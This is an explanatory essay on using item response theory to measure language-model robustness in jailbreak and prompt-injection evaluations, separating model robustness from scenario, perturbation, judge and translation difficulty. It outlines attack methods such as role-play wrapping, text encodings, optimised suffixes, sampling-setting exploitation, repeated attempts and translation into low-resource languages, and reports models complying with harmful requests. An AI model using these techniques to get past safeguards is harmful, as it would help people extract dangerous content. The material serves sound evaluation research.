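# Using item response theory to separate model robustness from scenario difficulty in adversarial evaluations

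## Attack success rates and the item response model

An adversarial evaluation tests how a language model behaves when someone tries to misuse it. Evaluators send the model harmful requests, often rewritten to get past its safeguards, and usually report how often it complies, which is called the attack success rate. Developers publish these rates when they release a model, and researchers use them to rank models and attack methods. A high rate can mean that the model is weak, that the evaluators picked hard cases, or that they tried many times, and the rate alone does not distinguish between these explanations.

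Examiners have long had the same problem, because a pupil who gets 60% on a hard exam may know more than one who gets 80% on an easy exam. Item response theory (IRT), which Frederic Lord, Georg Rasch and others developed in the 1950s and 1960s, addresses this by estimating each pupil's ability and each question's difficulty from the same answers. In 2026 several research groups applied IRT to safety tests, with the language model in place of the pupil and a safe response counted as a correct answer.

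### From request to rate

Maple, Yucel and colleagues describe a current evaluation of this kind, run by the consortium MLCommons, in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026). They began with 264 plainly worded requests, 24 for each of eleven kinds of harm, including violent crime, hate and breaches of privacy. They sent every request unchanged to eight language models to get a baseline. Then they perturbed the requests. A perturbation rewrites or wraps a request while keeping its aim, for instance by turning it into role-play or encoding the text. A scenario is one complete test case, meaning a request in the exact form and setting in which the model receives it. Psychometricians would call a scenario an item.

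Next comes the judge, which may be a person, a program or another language model, and which labels each response safe or unsafe. Maple and colleagues used a group of language models that first looks for a refusal and decodes any encoded text. It then gives two scores from 0 to 2, one for how far the response treats the harmful act as acceptable and one for how much practical help it gives. For most kinds of harm, a 2 on either score makes the response unsafe. The rate follows by division:

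attack success rate = unsafe responses to perturbed requests ÷ all judged responses to perturbed requests

Across the eight models, 11.08% of responses to plain requests were unsafe, compared with 18.65% of responses to perturbed requests. Role-play and template perturbations had the highest rate of unsafe responses, 35.7%. Encodings and small surface changes to the text had rates between 12% and 15%.

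Those percentages depend heavily on how the evaluators selected requests and perturbations. From a pool of about 12,000 prompts, they kept only requests that at least two of twelve screening models had answered unsafely, and favoured those that most of the other models had answered safely. They also tried each perturbation in several configurations on three development models and kept the configurations that succeeded most often. Both steps make sense for a test of safeguards, but they mean that the 18.65% figure reflects the selection as well as the eight models. An earlier release of the same benchmark found a rise of 19.8 percentage points from baseline to attack, compared with 7.6 in the new one. Maple and colleagues warn against reading this as progress, because the models, requests, perturbations and judge had all changed. They also could not always reproduce the rates in the papers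 from which they took their perturbations, partly because studies define success differently. Some count any response without an explicit refusal, while others require a real attempt at an answer, or an answer that fulfils the harmful aim.

Developers' reports are no easier to compare. VentureBeat compared their tests of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model will read. Anthropic's May 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.8 covered four settings and gave rates for several numbers of attempts, while OpenAI's April 2026 report on GPT-5.5 gave a single score for one setting.

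### What a rate is an estimate of

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, ask when a comparison of two attack success rates is meaningful. They borrow the statistical distinction between an estimate and the quantity it estimates. If 65% of the patients in a drug trial survive for three years, that percentage is an estimate of the survival rate among all the patients who might take the drug, which is what doctors want to know. An attack success rate is likewise an estimate of a probability, and a threat model specifies which probability. They define a threat model by three parts: the criterion for calling a response a success, a distribution over attackers' harmful goals, and the conditions under which attackers work, such as what they know about the target. If two studies differ in any of these parts, their rates may estimate different probabilities.

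They give two conditions that together are enough for a fair comparison of attack success rates. The first, which they call conceptual coherence, is that it makes sense to compare the two underlying probabilities. The second is that each rate is a valid measurement of its own probability. Comparing three-year survival under one drug with two-year survival under another would violate conceptual coherence, and a larger trial would not fix the problem.

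Yangsibo Huang and colleagues compared two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2023. Greedy Coordinate Gradient appends an optimised string of characters to the request. Generation Exploitation leaves the request unchanged and varies the model's sampling settings. The reported success rates were 0.31 for Greedy Coordinate Gradient and 0.89 for Generation Exploitation. But Huang's team drew only one response per request for Greedy Coordinate Gradient. For Generation Exploitation they drew 392, eight at each of 49 settings, used a classifier to pick the most promising one, and counted a success if the judge found it harmful. This is nearly the same as counting a success when any of the 392 responses is harmful.

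The arithmetic is short. Suppose that a single try succeeds with a probability of 1%. If the tries are independent, all 392 fail with probability 0.99^392, which is about 0.02, so at least one succeeds with probability

1 − 0.99^392 ≈ 0.98.

A model that withstands a request 99 times in 100 thus appears in the results as almost certain to fail on it.

Chouldechova and colleagues tested how much of the reported effect came from the way successes were counted. They took 100 harmful requests and sampled 49 responses to each at every one of the 49 settings, using the 7B and 13B chat versions of Llama 2. The chance that a single response succeeded stayed near 0.2 at almost every setting, but the chance that at least one of 49 succeeded rose with temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. At high temperature, many requests that had almost never succeeded gained a small chance of success,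 while others became less likely to succeed, so the average hardly changed. With repeated tries, those small chances often produced at least one success. They also sent 160 plain requests from another study to the 7B model, 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0, and got a success rate of 0.83. That study had reported 0.31 for one try at the plain requests and 0.88 for its best attack. The judges were not identical, so 0.83 and 0.88 are only roughly comparable, but the small gap suggests that the attack achieved little more than repeating the plain requests would.

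Llama 2 is an old model and its rates are a poor guide to current ones, but success rates still rise with the number of attempts in newer systems. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives a success rate for strong prompt injections of 4.7% at one attempt, 33.6% at ten and 63% at a hundred. If every scenario had the same 4.7% chance of failure on each independent attempt, the rate would be 38% after ten attempts, and after a hundred it would be 99% instead of 63%. The most likely reason for the gap is that the scenarios are very unequal, with attacks succeeding quickly in some and hardly ever in others. The Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on adversarial testing, therefore recommends that evaluators report how the chance of success varies across requests instead of a single average.

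Validity can also fail, even with one try per request. Judges make errors, and some prompts in "harmful" sets are harmless, so a model that answers them raises the attack success rate without doing anything unsafe. Chouldechova and colleagues found one prompt in the set of 160 that asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts under "political activities", they thought that one clearly broke OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two clearly did not break it.

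### The Rasch and two-parameter models

A shared threat model settles the criterion and the number of tries. It leaves open what to do when two language models have faced different scenarios, or when someone wants to know how hard each scenario was. Georg Rasch, a Danish mathematician, published the simplest answer in 1960. In the notation of safety testing it is

P(safe) = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

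The language model's robustness is θ (theta), and the scenario's difficulty is b. Difficulty is measured from the model's side, so a strong attack has a high b. The probability of a safe response is σ(θ − b), where the logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. This probability depends only on the gap between θ and b. It is 50% when they are equal, 73% when θ is one unit higher, and 88% when θ is two units higher. The unit is the logit, the logarithm of the odds, so each extra logit multiplies the odds of a safe response by e, about 2.7.

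The two-parameter logistic model, or 2PL, adds a positive number a for each scenario:

P(safe) = σ(a(θ − b)).

The parameter a is the scenario's discrimination. Plotting P(safe) against θ gives an S-shaped line called the item characteristic curve. The curve crosses one half where θ equals the difficulty b, and a determines how steep it is there. If one language model is a logit below the scenario's difficulty and another is a logit above it, their chances of a safe response are 12% and 88% when a = 2. When a = 0.5, the chances are 38% and 62%, so the scenario distinguishes the two models much less well. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) uses the 2PL as its main tool for analysing eight safety benchmarks and up to 192 language models.

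The meaning of the probability depends on how evaluators collect responses. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues took one response per scenario at temperature zero, where a language model usually gives the same answer each time. Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, note that this determinism changes how the probability should be interpreted. A 73% chance of a safe response must then describe how often responses are safe across many scenarios of equal difficulty, or many models of equal robustness, rather than across 100 repeats of one scenario. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, instead sampled each prompt ten times, so some of the uncertainty in their data comes from the sampling itself.

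A language model that refuses everything, including harmless requests, will get a very high robustness estimate, θ, on a test made only of harmful requests. The Stanford AIMS Lab therefore advises evaluators to include harmless requests and check for over-refusal.

A small example shows how raw rates can mislead. Set a = 1 everywhere. Language model A has θ = 1 and language model B has θ = 0, so A is the more robust. One set of scenarios is hard, with b = 2, and the other is easy, with b = −1. The equation gives these shares of safe responses:

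| | Hard scenarios (b = 2) | Easy scenarios (b = −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Model A (θ = 1) | 27% | 88% |
| Model B (θ = 0) | 12% | 73% |

A does better in both columns. But suppose one laboratory tests A on the hard set and another tests B on the easy set. They will publish attack success rates of 73% for A and 27% for B, and readers will conclude that B is much safer.

No statistical method can undo this from the two rates alone. The 27% places A one logit below the difficulty of the hard set, and the 73% places B one logit above that of the easy set, but the distance between the two sets is unknown. Estimating it requires some overlap. Suppose that a third language model takes both sets and responds safely to 50% of the hard scenarios and 95% of the easy ones. These rates are 0 and about 3 in logits, so the hard set is about three logits harder. A is then about two logits above the easy set's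 difficulty and B is one above it, which recovers the true order, with A more robust than B. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues give this as an advantage of θ over a raw pass rate, since θ stays on a common scale when language models answer different subsets of items. The items must first have been calibrated together.

Logits also show how much repeated tries can affect a result. A 99% chance of a safe response means that θ is 4.6 logits above b. If any unsafe response in 392 tries counts as a failure, the chance of passing falls to 2%, which corresponds to θ being 3.9 logits below b. The scenario looks 8.5 logits harder because of the counting rule alone, with the same request and the same language model.

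### How much each scenario contributes

Scenarios differ in how much they reveal about θ. Under the 2PL the usual measure is the Fisher information, which Fonseca Rivera and colleagues give as

I(θ) = a²P(1 − P),

with P short for P(safe). The product P(1 − P) is largest at P = 0.5, so a scenario is most informative about models whose robustness is close to its difficulty. With a = 1 the information there is 0.25, and at a distance of four logits it has dropped to 0.018. High discrimination helps near b and can hurt further away. A scenario with a = 2 has information of 1 at its own difficulty, but two logits off it has 0.07, less than the 0.10 of a scenario with a = 1.

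If responses are independent given θ, the information from each scenario adds, and the standard error of the θ estimate is roughly one over the square root of the total. A hundred scenarios whose difficulty matches a language model's θ, with a = 1, give a standard error of 0.2 logits. A hundred scenarios that are four logits too easy give about 0.75, which is too large to distinguish A from B in the table with any confidence.

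In the MLCommons baseline, plain requests about violent crime drew unsafe responses only 1.56% of the time. With 24 requests and eight language models, that is three responses out of 192, too few to tell much about which model is the most robust. Under perturbation, the share rose to 16.67%. As a rough guide, putting these two averages into P(1 − P) gives about nine times as much information per response under perturbation, if discrimination stays the same. Perturbations are therefore useful even apart from their realism, because they make the test hard enough for current language models to differ.

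An evaluator can also choose scenarios by their information during the test. In computerised adaptive testing, the program re-estimates θ after each response and then chooses the most informative scenario at the new estimate. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten scenarios chosen this way were enough for several of their benchmarks, which cut the cost of evaluation by 97% to 99%.

### When comparisons do not depend on the scenarios

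The Rasch model has a property that no raw rate has. Take the log-odds of a safe response for A and for B on the same scenario and subtract:

(θ_A − b) − (θ_B − b) = θ_A − θ_B.

The difficulty cancels, so A's odds of a safe response are about 2.7 times B's in both the hard and easy columns of the table, and would be at any other difficulty. The percentage gap between A and B does vary with difficulty. It is 15 points in both columns but would be 24 points at b = 0.5. Rasch called the odds ratio's independence from difficulty "specific objectivity", and his followers regard it as a requirement for measurement in general. Truong and Koyejo compare it to measuring temperature, where a mercury thermometer and an alcohol thermometer should give the same reading for the same water.

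Under the Rasch model, the number of safe responses a language model gives on a set of scenarios contains all the information its responses provide about θ, regardless of which scenarios it failed. So if every language model faces the same scenarios and the Rasch model holds, ranking them by attack success rate gives the same result as ranking them by θ. IRT is useful when the scenarios differ between language models, or when the scenario difficulties are of interest.

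All of this depends on the equation fitting the data. If scenarios differ in discrimination, a, the same subtraction gives a(θ_A − θ_B). Difficulty still drops out, but the gap now varies with the scenario, and it is four times as large at a = 2 as at a = 0.5. The order of difficulty can also change from one language model to another. If both of those scenarios have b = 0, the one with a = 2 is easier for a model at θ = 1 and harder for a model at θ = −1. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues rejected equal discrimination on all eight of their safety benchmarks, and the estimated values of a differed by roughly a factor of ten within each benchmark.

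Psychometricians disagree about what to do with items that do not fit the Rasch model. As Truong and Koyejo describe the dispute, the Rasch school would discard them on the ground that they measure something else, while most other users of IRT would keep them and estimate a separate discrimination parameter a for each. Keeping them seems the safer default for adversarial tests, because real attackers may still use an attack that fits the curve badly. But the comparison of two language models then depends on estimates of a and b for every scenario, and errors in those estimates carry over into θ.

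Neither model gives θ a natural zero, since adding 5 to every θ and every b leaves all the predicted probabilities unchanged. In the 2PL the unit is arbitrary too, because doubling every θ and b while halving every a also changes nothing. The Rasch model gets its unit only from the convention that every slope equals 1. Analysts therefore have to fix the scale by convention. In one of their exercises, Truong and Koyejo make the difficulties sum to zero. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues assume that robustness follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and Zhang and colleagues take English as the reference against which they measure other languages. Under a convention like that of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, a θ of 0 means roughly average for the language models in the sample, and the same model would get a lower θ in a more robust sample. A θ of 0 does not mean "unsafe"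 or "half safe" under any of these conventions.

### The assumptions

The comparisons above rest on four assumptions, and safety data put some strain on each of them.

The item response model assumes unidimensionality, meaning that a single trait, θ, explains the differences between language models. If skill at reading encoded text also affects which models comply, then θ mixes robustness with reading skill, in proportions that depend on how many encoded scenarios the test contains. Researchers have tested this assumption on several safety benchmarks.

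The item response model also assumes local independence, which means that once θ is fixed, knowing that a language model failed one scenario does not help predict its response to another. This assumption is doubtful for a benchmark that perturbs the same request in eleven ways, because a language model with a weakness on that topic may fail all eleven versions.

The curve has to rise, meaning that a more robust language model always has a better chance of responding safely. Maple and colleagues describe how it might not. A language model that cannot decode an encoded request responds harmlessly because it has not understood the request, while a more capable model understands and complies unless its safety training covers encoded text. If robustness and capability grow together across the tested models, the curve for such a scenario could fall before it rises.

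Lastly, a and b have to be the same for every language model. In the Rasch model, b cancelled because A and B shared it. If each had its own b, the subtraction would leave the difference in difficulty mixed into the difference in robustness. A scenario shows differential item functioning (DIF) when it is harder, or less discriminating, for one group of language models than for another group of equal robustness. A gap between the two groups' attack success rates is not by itself DIF, since one group may be less robust.

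## Splitting difficulty between the request and the perturbation

In the Rasch and two-parameter models, each scenario has a single difficulty, b. An evaluator who has perturbed a request usually wants to know how much of that difficulty comes from the request and how much from the perturbation. The obvious method is to measure the rate of unsafe responses with and without the perturbation and take the difference. Maple and colleagues report this difference for each kind of harm as the Resilience Gap.

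### Why subtracting rates misleads

Suppose that a perturbation makes every request 1.5 logits harder. A request that used to draw unsafe responses 1% of the time now draws them 4.3% of the time, and a request that started at 20% goes to 52.8%. The perturbation looks ten times as strong on the riskier request if we compare the differences in rates, 32.8 percentage points and 3.3. It looks stronger on the safer request if we compare the ratios, because that request's rate rose 4.3-fold and the riskier one's rose 2.6-fold. The odds of an unsafe response grew by the same factor in both cases, about 4.5.

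Converting average rates to logits afterwards only partly solves the problem. If half the requests start at 1% and half at 20%, and the perturbation raises each by 1.5 logits, the average goes from 10.5% to 28.6%, a rise of only 1.2 logits. An analyst therefore has to estimate the shift scenario by scenario, as an item response model does.

Real data can also contradict the assumption of a constant shift. In the MLCommons test, baseline rates ranged from 1.56% for violent crime to 20.31% for sexual content. Under perturbation, Maple and colleagues recorded a rate of 16.67% for violent crime. The same shift would raise sexual content to about 76%, but no kind of harm exceeded 22.66%. The calculation is rough because these figures are averages over many requests and eight language models, but the mismatch is large enough to suggest that the perturbations affected some requests much more than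 others.

### From mental operations to judges

Psychologists worked out how to split an item's difficulty long before anyone tested language models. Gerhard Fischer, of the University of Vienna, published the linear logistic test model (LLTM) in 1973. In *The Linear Logistic Test Model* (1995), Fischer traces it to the idea that the difficulty of a question depends on the difficulty of the mental operations needed to solve it. The LLTM is a Rasch model in which each item's difficulty is a sum of contributions from its known properties. For a safety test, the simplest version is

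b = β + γ,

where β (beta) is the difficulty of the request and γ (gamma) is the difficulty that the perturbation adds. With 100 requests and 10 perturbations there are 1,000 scenarios but only 110 numbers to estimate, and the sum also predicts the difficulty of combinations that nobody has tried.

In *Descriptive and explanatory item response models*, a chapter of their 2004 book, Wilson and De Boeck applied the LLTM to a questionnaire about verbal aggression. They call the LLTM explanatory because it derives each item's difficulty from the item's properties, whereas a descriptive model gives every item its own difficulty. The questionnaire asked 316 people whether they would curse, scold or shout in four annoying situations, such as when a bus fails to stop. Each question had one version about what people would want to do and another about what they would actually do. Crossing the situations,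 behaviours and versions gave 24 items, much as a safety benchmark crosses requests with perturbations. The LLTM replaced the 24 difficulties with five numbers and fitted the data significantly worse, but the difficulties it implied had a correlation of 0.94 with those estimated individually.

The LLTM typically fails the significance test even when it explains most of the variation. De Boeck, Bakker and colleagues (2011) point out in *The Estimation of Item Response Models with the lmer Function* that it resembles a regression that has to explain all the variance, so researchers almost always reject it. They add an error term for each item to capture the difficulty the model leaves unexplained. On the same questionnaire, this leftover difficulty had a standard deviation of 0.21 logits for the "want" items and 0.46 for the "do" items. In a safety test, it would be the interaction between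 request and perturbation, and it could be just as uneven. An encoding might add nearly the same difficulty to every request, while role-play might suit some requests much better than others.

Difficulty can also come from the person who marks the answer. John Linacre, at the University of Chicago, developed the many-facet Rasch model in the late 1980s for examinations in which judges rate each performance. Adams and Wu (2010), in *The Analysis of Rater Effects*, credit Linacre with recognising that test-takers often face a composite of simpler parts, and not a single item. When the judge only decides between pass and fail, the many-facet model is

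log-odds of a pass = ability − difficulty of the task − severity of the judge.

*A Facets Model for Judgmental Scoring* (Linacre, Wright and Lunz, 1990) applied a version of the model with a four-point scale to an examination of 287 laboratory technicians. The most severe of the 15 judges had an estimated severity of 0.51 logits and the most lenient −0.35. One candidate who scored 25 out of 45 was estimated to have slightly more ability than another who scored 33, because severe judges had marked the first candidate and lenient judges the second.

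They could make this correction only because the judges had rotated among the tasks. If one judge had marked every answer to one task and another judge every answer to a second task, nobody could have known whether a low average came from a hard task or a severe judge. Similarly, if a benchmark presents all its fraud requests as role-play and all its weapons requests in code, no analysis can separate β from γ. Enough requests must appear under several perturbations to link all the scenarios, but the design need not include every combination. An evaluator can also treat the judge as another part of the difficulty. *Dual Optimal* (2026) does this for ordinary conversation, with one equation that includes the quality of a language model's response, the severity of the judge, the strictness of the scoring criterion and the difficulty of the question.

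In all these sums, a perturbation affects every language model equally. De Boeck and colleagues describe an extension, the random-weight LLTM, in which the effect of an item property varies from person to person. In a safety test, this would let the effect of role-play vary from one language model to another. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) places language models and items in a shared space, where the distance between them affects the chance of a correct response. This method needs no labels for the perturbations, so it could reveal a weakness nobody had thought to name, though someone would still have to work out what the nearby items have in common.

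Such terms give up specific objectivity, so the Rasch school would reject them. *Rating the Raters* (2026) follows that school's rule in applying the many-facet model to language model evaluation. In an adversarial test, the rule could mean discarding the role-play scenarios when they reveal that one developer's models are unusually weak against role-play.

### Translation as a perturbation

Zhang and colleagues combine all these parts in one equation, with translation as the perturbation:

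P(safe) = σ(α_i[(θ_j + δ_jL) − (β_i + γ_L + τ_iL)]).

The subscripts i, j and L stand for the request, the language model and the language. Discrimination, written a in the two-parameter model, is written α (alpha) here. The table defines the other terms and shows how each would change the chance of a safe response in a hypothetical example with α = 1.

| Term | Meaning | Example | P(safe) so far |
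|---|---|---|---|
| θ_j, β_i | Robustness of the language model; difficulty of the request in English | 1, −2 | 95% |
| γ_L | Difficulty that the language adds to every request | 0.5 | 92% |
| τ_iL | Extra difficulty of this request in this language | 1 | 82% |
| δ_jL | Change in this language model's robustness in this language | −0.5 | 73% |

For English, Zhang and colleagues set γ, τ (tau) and δ (delta) to zero, so θ is robustness in English and the other terms describe departures from it. The terms inside the brackets are in units of θ, and α converts them to logits. α averaged 2.72 in their data, so a change of 0.5 inside the brackets equals a change of about 1.4 logits for a typical request.

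Their requests came from MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful requests in English and nine other languages, including Chinese, Italian, Swahili and Javanese. They sent them to 16 language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, and ran most of the models at four levels of sampling randomness, for 61 configurations in all. They collected ten responses per scenario from each configuration, a number they chose with the help of a simulation, for a total of 1.9 million. GPT-5.2 labeled every response safe or unsafe, and two human evaluators agreed with its labels on 93% and 97% of a sample of 300. Most of the language models were small or cheap versions such as GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, so the estimates are a poor guide to the strongest current systems.

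The estimates were highly repeatable. When Zhang and colleagues split the data in half, estimates from the two halves correlated at 0.995 for θ, 0.985 for β and 0.904 for τ. Across different random starting points for the fitting program, 90 of the 100 highest τ values stayed in the top 100. These results rule out τ being mostly noise, but they don't show that it reflects anything about safety, because a badly translated request will give the same odd result every time.

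Including τ also improved predictions. Zhang and colleagues held out a random fifth of the data and measured how often the equation gave a safe response a higher predicted probability than an unsafe one. The figure was 94% with τ and 89% without it. When they held out a whole language, it was 87.5% either way, because estimating τ for a language requires responses in that language. Similarly, an evaluator facing a new perturbation can use earlier results to help predict how robust each language model is and how hard each request is, but not which requests the new perturbation will suit.

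### Language models that are least safe in English

Earlier studies had found that safeguards were weakest in low-resource languages, which have relatively little text to train on. GPT models fitted this pattern and were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese. But 22 of the 61 configurations had their highest rate of unsafe responses in English. These were all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok models, all four of DeepSeek's and two of the five for Claude. Across all Grok configurations, 22.0% of responses were unsafe in English and 12.3% in Bengali.

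This is why the equation needs δ. With γ alone, each language would be harder or easier for every language model by the same amount, and the opposite patterns of GPT and Grok would partly cancel out.

The choice of scale matters here too. The eight Grok configurations without step-by-step reasoning gave unsafe responses 35.4% of the time in English and 18.8% in Bengali, while the eight with reasoning did so 10.0% and 6.8% of the time. The gap between the languages is about five times as large without reasoning in percentage points (16.6 against 3.2), but only about twice as large in logits (0.86 against 0.42), so reasoning reduced the reversal much less than it appears to in percentage points.

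As with encoded requests, a response to a Bengali request may look safe only because the language model did not understand it. Zhang and colleagues found signs of incomprehension in about 2% of Grok's responses. Removing those changed the rates by less than one percentage point, and English remained 6 to 9 points less safe than the low-resource languages. They also read 300 pairs of responses from the reversed configurations and found that the English response typically complied in detail while its counterpart was a short refusal.

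The reversal also held when the reference language changed. Zhang and colleagues refitted the equation nine times, each with a different language as the reference, and found between 19 and 22 configurations least safe in English. On XSafety, another multilingual benchmark, the number was 22 out of 53, but that group contained eight more GPT configurations and eight fewer Grok ones than on the first benchmark. XSafety therefore supports the claim that some language models are less safe in English, but it is weaker evidence that this is a fixed property of particular model families.

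### What lies behind τ

The median magnitude of τ is 0.46, and the largest γ has a magnitude of about 0.7, so which request an evaluator translates matters nearly as much as which language they choose. Of the requests that did not serve as anchors, 44% were harder in Javanese than in English, as were 34% in Swahili and between 17% and 27% in each of the other languages.

Translation quality, the obvious candidate explanation, accounted for only about 1% of the variance in τ. Zhang and colleagues got similarly weak results from four automatic measures. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali also rated 945 translations and found notable problems in 11% of them, although MultiJail's creators had described the set as natively translated. These ratings had almost no correlation with τ.

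However, six of the 50 highest τ values in the three rated languages belonged to severe mistranslations, where chance would predict about two. In Bengali, a request about hot-wiring a car became one about warming up a car, and "drugs" became "medicine" in another request. In Chinese, a request about drugging someone's drink became one about secretly drinking it. The Stanford AIMS Lab defines a perturbation as a change that preserves the meaning of the request, so by that definition these translations are different requests.

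Most of the six mistranslations made the request less harmful, which should have made unsafe responses rarer. Yet the judge labelled 57% of the responses to the Bengali car request unsafe. The language models may have guessed the original meaning, or the judge may have penalised harmless advice, but Zhang and colleagues do not say which.

The car request also accounts for seven of the 15 highest τ values, in seven different languages. Zhang and colleagues report that high values cluster in concrete harms such as theft and weapons, and that theft has the highest average among the top 100, at 4.02. Without those seven entries, the theft average falls to about 2.1, level with bullying and discrimination, which leaves little evidence that theft is a distinctive category. The weapons average of 2.70 does not depend on this request.

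When a request stands out in seven languages, the cause may be its English wording, since τ measures departures from English. "Hot-wire" is an idiom that directly suggests theft, and a language model may readily refuse a request that contains the word but not one that paraphrases it. A further analysis by Zhang and colleagues is consistent with this explanation. They looked for common patterns in τ across the nine languages and found that the leading one was for a request to be harder or easier in all of them at once.

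Cultural differences may account for some of the remaining high values. Native speakers examined 30 high-τ requests with perfect translations and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. Some of the 12 mentioned American institutions such as the FBI or the Social Security number, and five seemed less threatening, less specific or different in tone in the other language. Because the sample is small, Zhang and colleagues treat this only as a plausible contributing factor. The native speakers examined only high-τ requests, so it is unclear whether mismatches are rarer among the others.

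Disagreement between judges was another possible explanation for τ. Zhang and colleagues had Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro rejudge 9,450 responses, found a correlation of only about 0.1 between the size of τ and disagreement, and concluded that τ is not mainly a product of the judging. That conclusion is reasonable for τ as a whole, but among the 100 largest values the judges disagreed on 17.7% of responses, compared with 9.8% elsewhere. Evaluators who use τ to find problem scenarios will look at those values, so they should have people check the labels first.

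Neither the ambiguity of the English request nor the length of the translation explained τ. Language and kind of harm together accounted for 8.2% of its variance. The causes that Zhang and colleagues identified thus explain some of the outliers but very little of the rest. Part of the reason is that τ is whatever the other terms leave unexplained, and there is no reason to expect that to have a single cause.

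The ranking of the outliers also depends on the reference language. When Zhang and colleagues compared the 100 highest τ values under different reference languages, two lists typically shared about 55 entries, far more than the three or four expected by chance. Some of the disagreement is unavoidable because a reference language has no τ values of its own. Still, a high τ is better evidence that something is odd about a request's translations than that a particular language is the problem.

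### Dividing the effect between language and model

An evaluator cannot answer some questions about these terms from the responses, however many they collect. For any language, adding the same constant to γ and to every language model's δ leaves every predicted probability unchanged, because the constant cancels in the subtraction inside the brackets.

Suppose that moving from English to Swahili lowers robustness relative to difficulty by 1.0 units for language model A and by 0.2 for language model B. One description is that Swahili adds 0.6 to the difficulty of every request, while A is 0.4 weaker than usual in Swahili and B is 0.4 stronger. Another is that Swahili adds no difficulty, and A and B are weaker by 1.0 and 0.2. A third is that Swahili adds 1.0, A is unaffected and B gains 0.8. All three fit any data equally well and give the same total drop for each model, and so the same 0.8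 difference between A and B. "Swahili is a hard language" and "these models are weak in Swahili" are therefore two ways of describing the same results.

The analyst has to choose by convention, as with the zero point of θ. *Dual Optimal* makes its judges' severities sum to zero, and does the same for its scoring criteria and questions. *The Masked Advantage* (2026), which tests cultural knowledge in several languages, gives each question the same difficulty in every language and attributes the whole effect of language to the language model's ability. This corresponds to the second description of A and B. It makes comparisons between languages simple, since the difficulty cancels, but it assumes that τ is zero. The mistranslations in MultiJail show how that assumption can fail.

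Setting the English terms to zero leaves the split between γ and δ undetermined for the other nine languages. The natural convention would be to make δ average zero within each language, so that γ is the average effect of translation on the language models in the study. In Zhang and colleagues' estimates, δ averages −0.26 outside English, so it contains part of this common effect. The shares of requests that are harder in translation, such as the 44% for Javanese, omit that part because they count only γ and τ. Moving the average of δ into γ would raise γ by 0.26 on average, and more requests would then count as harder than in English, although the predicted responses would stay the same.

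Centring δ also has a drawback, because the value of γ then depends on which language models are in the study. Grok accounted for 16 of the 61 configurations, and without them the average effect of Bengali would look worse for safety. A statement such as "role-play adds 1.5 logits" would also depend on the models included, so evaluators who publish one should say which language models they averaged over and which constraint they used.

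A constant can move in the same way between γ, which applies to the whole language, and the τ values of its individual requests. Zhang and colleagues prevent this by holding τ close to zero for 40 anchor items and using a prior distribution that pulls most of the remaining τ values toward zero while letting a few stay large. Because this prior builds in the assumption that translation has no unusual effect on most requests, an evaluator cannot report the rarity of large τ values as a finding.

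### Whether a perturbation changes discrimination

In the equation, α has only the subscript i, so a request has the same discrimination in all ten languages. Translation can make the request harder or easier but cannot weaken its connection to robustness. This simplification is convenient for translation but would be risky for encoding, because responses to encoded requests also depend on the model's reading skill.

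If a perturbation changes α, an equation that assumes α is fixed will attribute the change to δ. For example, a request might have α = 2 and a difficulty of zero, and a perturbation might lower α to 0.5 without changing the difficulty. A language model at θ = 1 would then respond safely 62% of the time instead of 88%, and one at θ = −1 would do so 38% of the time instead of 12%. An equation that keeps α at 2 can match these rates only with a δ of −0.75 for the robust language model and +0.75 for the weak one. The analyst would conclude that the perturbation exposes a special weakness in robust models, but it actually makes the scenario less informative about all of them.

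The translation data show signs of this problem. As a check on their anchors, Zhang and colleagues ran a separate test for requests whose slope differs between English and another language. On average, it flagged each anchor in 3.0 of the nine languages and each of the other requests it covered in 5.6. With this many responses, such tests flag even small differences, and the 61 configurations are not independent, so the counts are probably too high. Even so, they are hard to reconcile with a slope that never changes.

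The estimates of δ are consistent with this. The Grok configurations without reasoning had the lowest θ in the study, averaging −0.36 against 0.92 overall, and their δ values were mostly positive, while Claude and GPT models tended to have negative values. A flatter slope outside English would produce this pattern even if no model had a special weakness. But a flatter slope cannot fully explain the pattern, because DeepSeek's model shows the same reversal as Grok with an unsafe rate of only about 3%.

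A small extension of the equation would test the assumption directly:

P(safe) = σ(α_i λ_L[(θ_j + δ_jL) − (β_i + γ_L + τ_iL)]).

The new term λ (lambda) multiplies the discrimination of every request in a language, or under any other perturbation. It equals 1 for the unperturbed version, and a λ of 0.5 would mean that the perturbation halves the discrimination. The analyst would fit the equation once with every λ fixed at 1 and once with λ free, then check which fit better predicts held-out responses. To allow for perturbations that affect some requests more than others, each combination of request and perturbation could have its own discrimination, with a prior that keeps it close to α_i λ_L unless there is strong evidence against that in the data.

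The extension is harder to fit than the original sums. The standard mixed-model software that De Boeck and colleagues describe cannot fit it, because discrimination multiplies the other parameters instead of adding to them. The Bayesian methods that Zhang and colleagues already use can. The extension also requires language models that vary widely in robustness, because a slope cannot be estimated from models that are all equally robust. The free δ terms can produce the same pattern as a flatter slope, as in the example above, so the analyst would have to shrink them toward zero or leave them out of the comparison.

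A λ well below 1 would show that the perturbed scenarios depend less on robustness, but not what they depend on instead. The Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook gives an equation in which each item has separate discriminations for two traits, ordinary ability and adversarial robustness. If encoded requests had a low discrimination for robustness and a high one for ordinary ability, the evaluator would know that the encoding had partly turned a safety test into a test of decoding.

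## Whether safety is one trait or several

The Rasch and two-parameter models assume that a single trait, θ, explains how language models differ in safety. Research groups that studied this in 2026 disagreed on whether safety benchmarks measure one, two or three traits. They used different benchmarks and checks, and some of those checks cannot show how many traits a benchmark measures.

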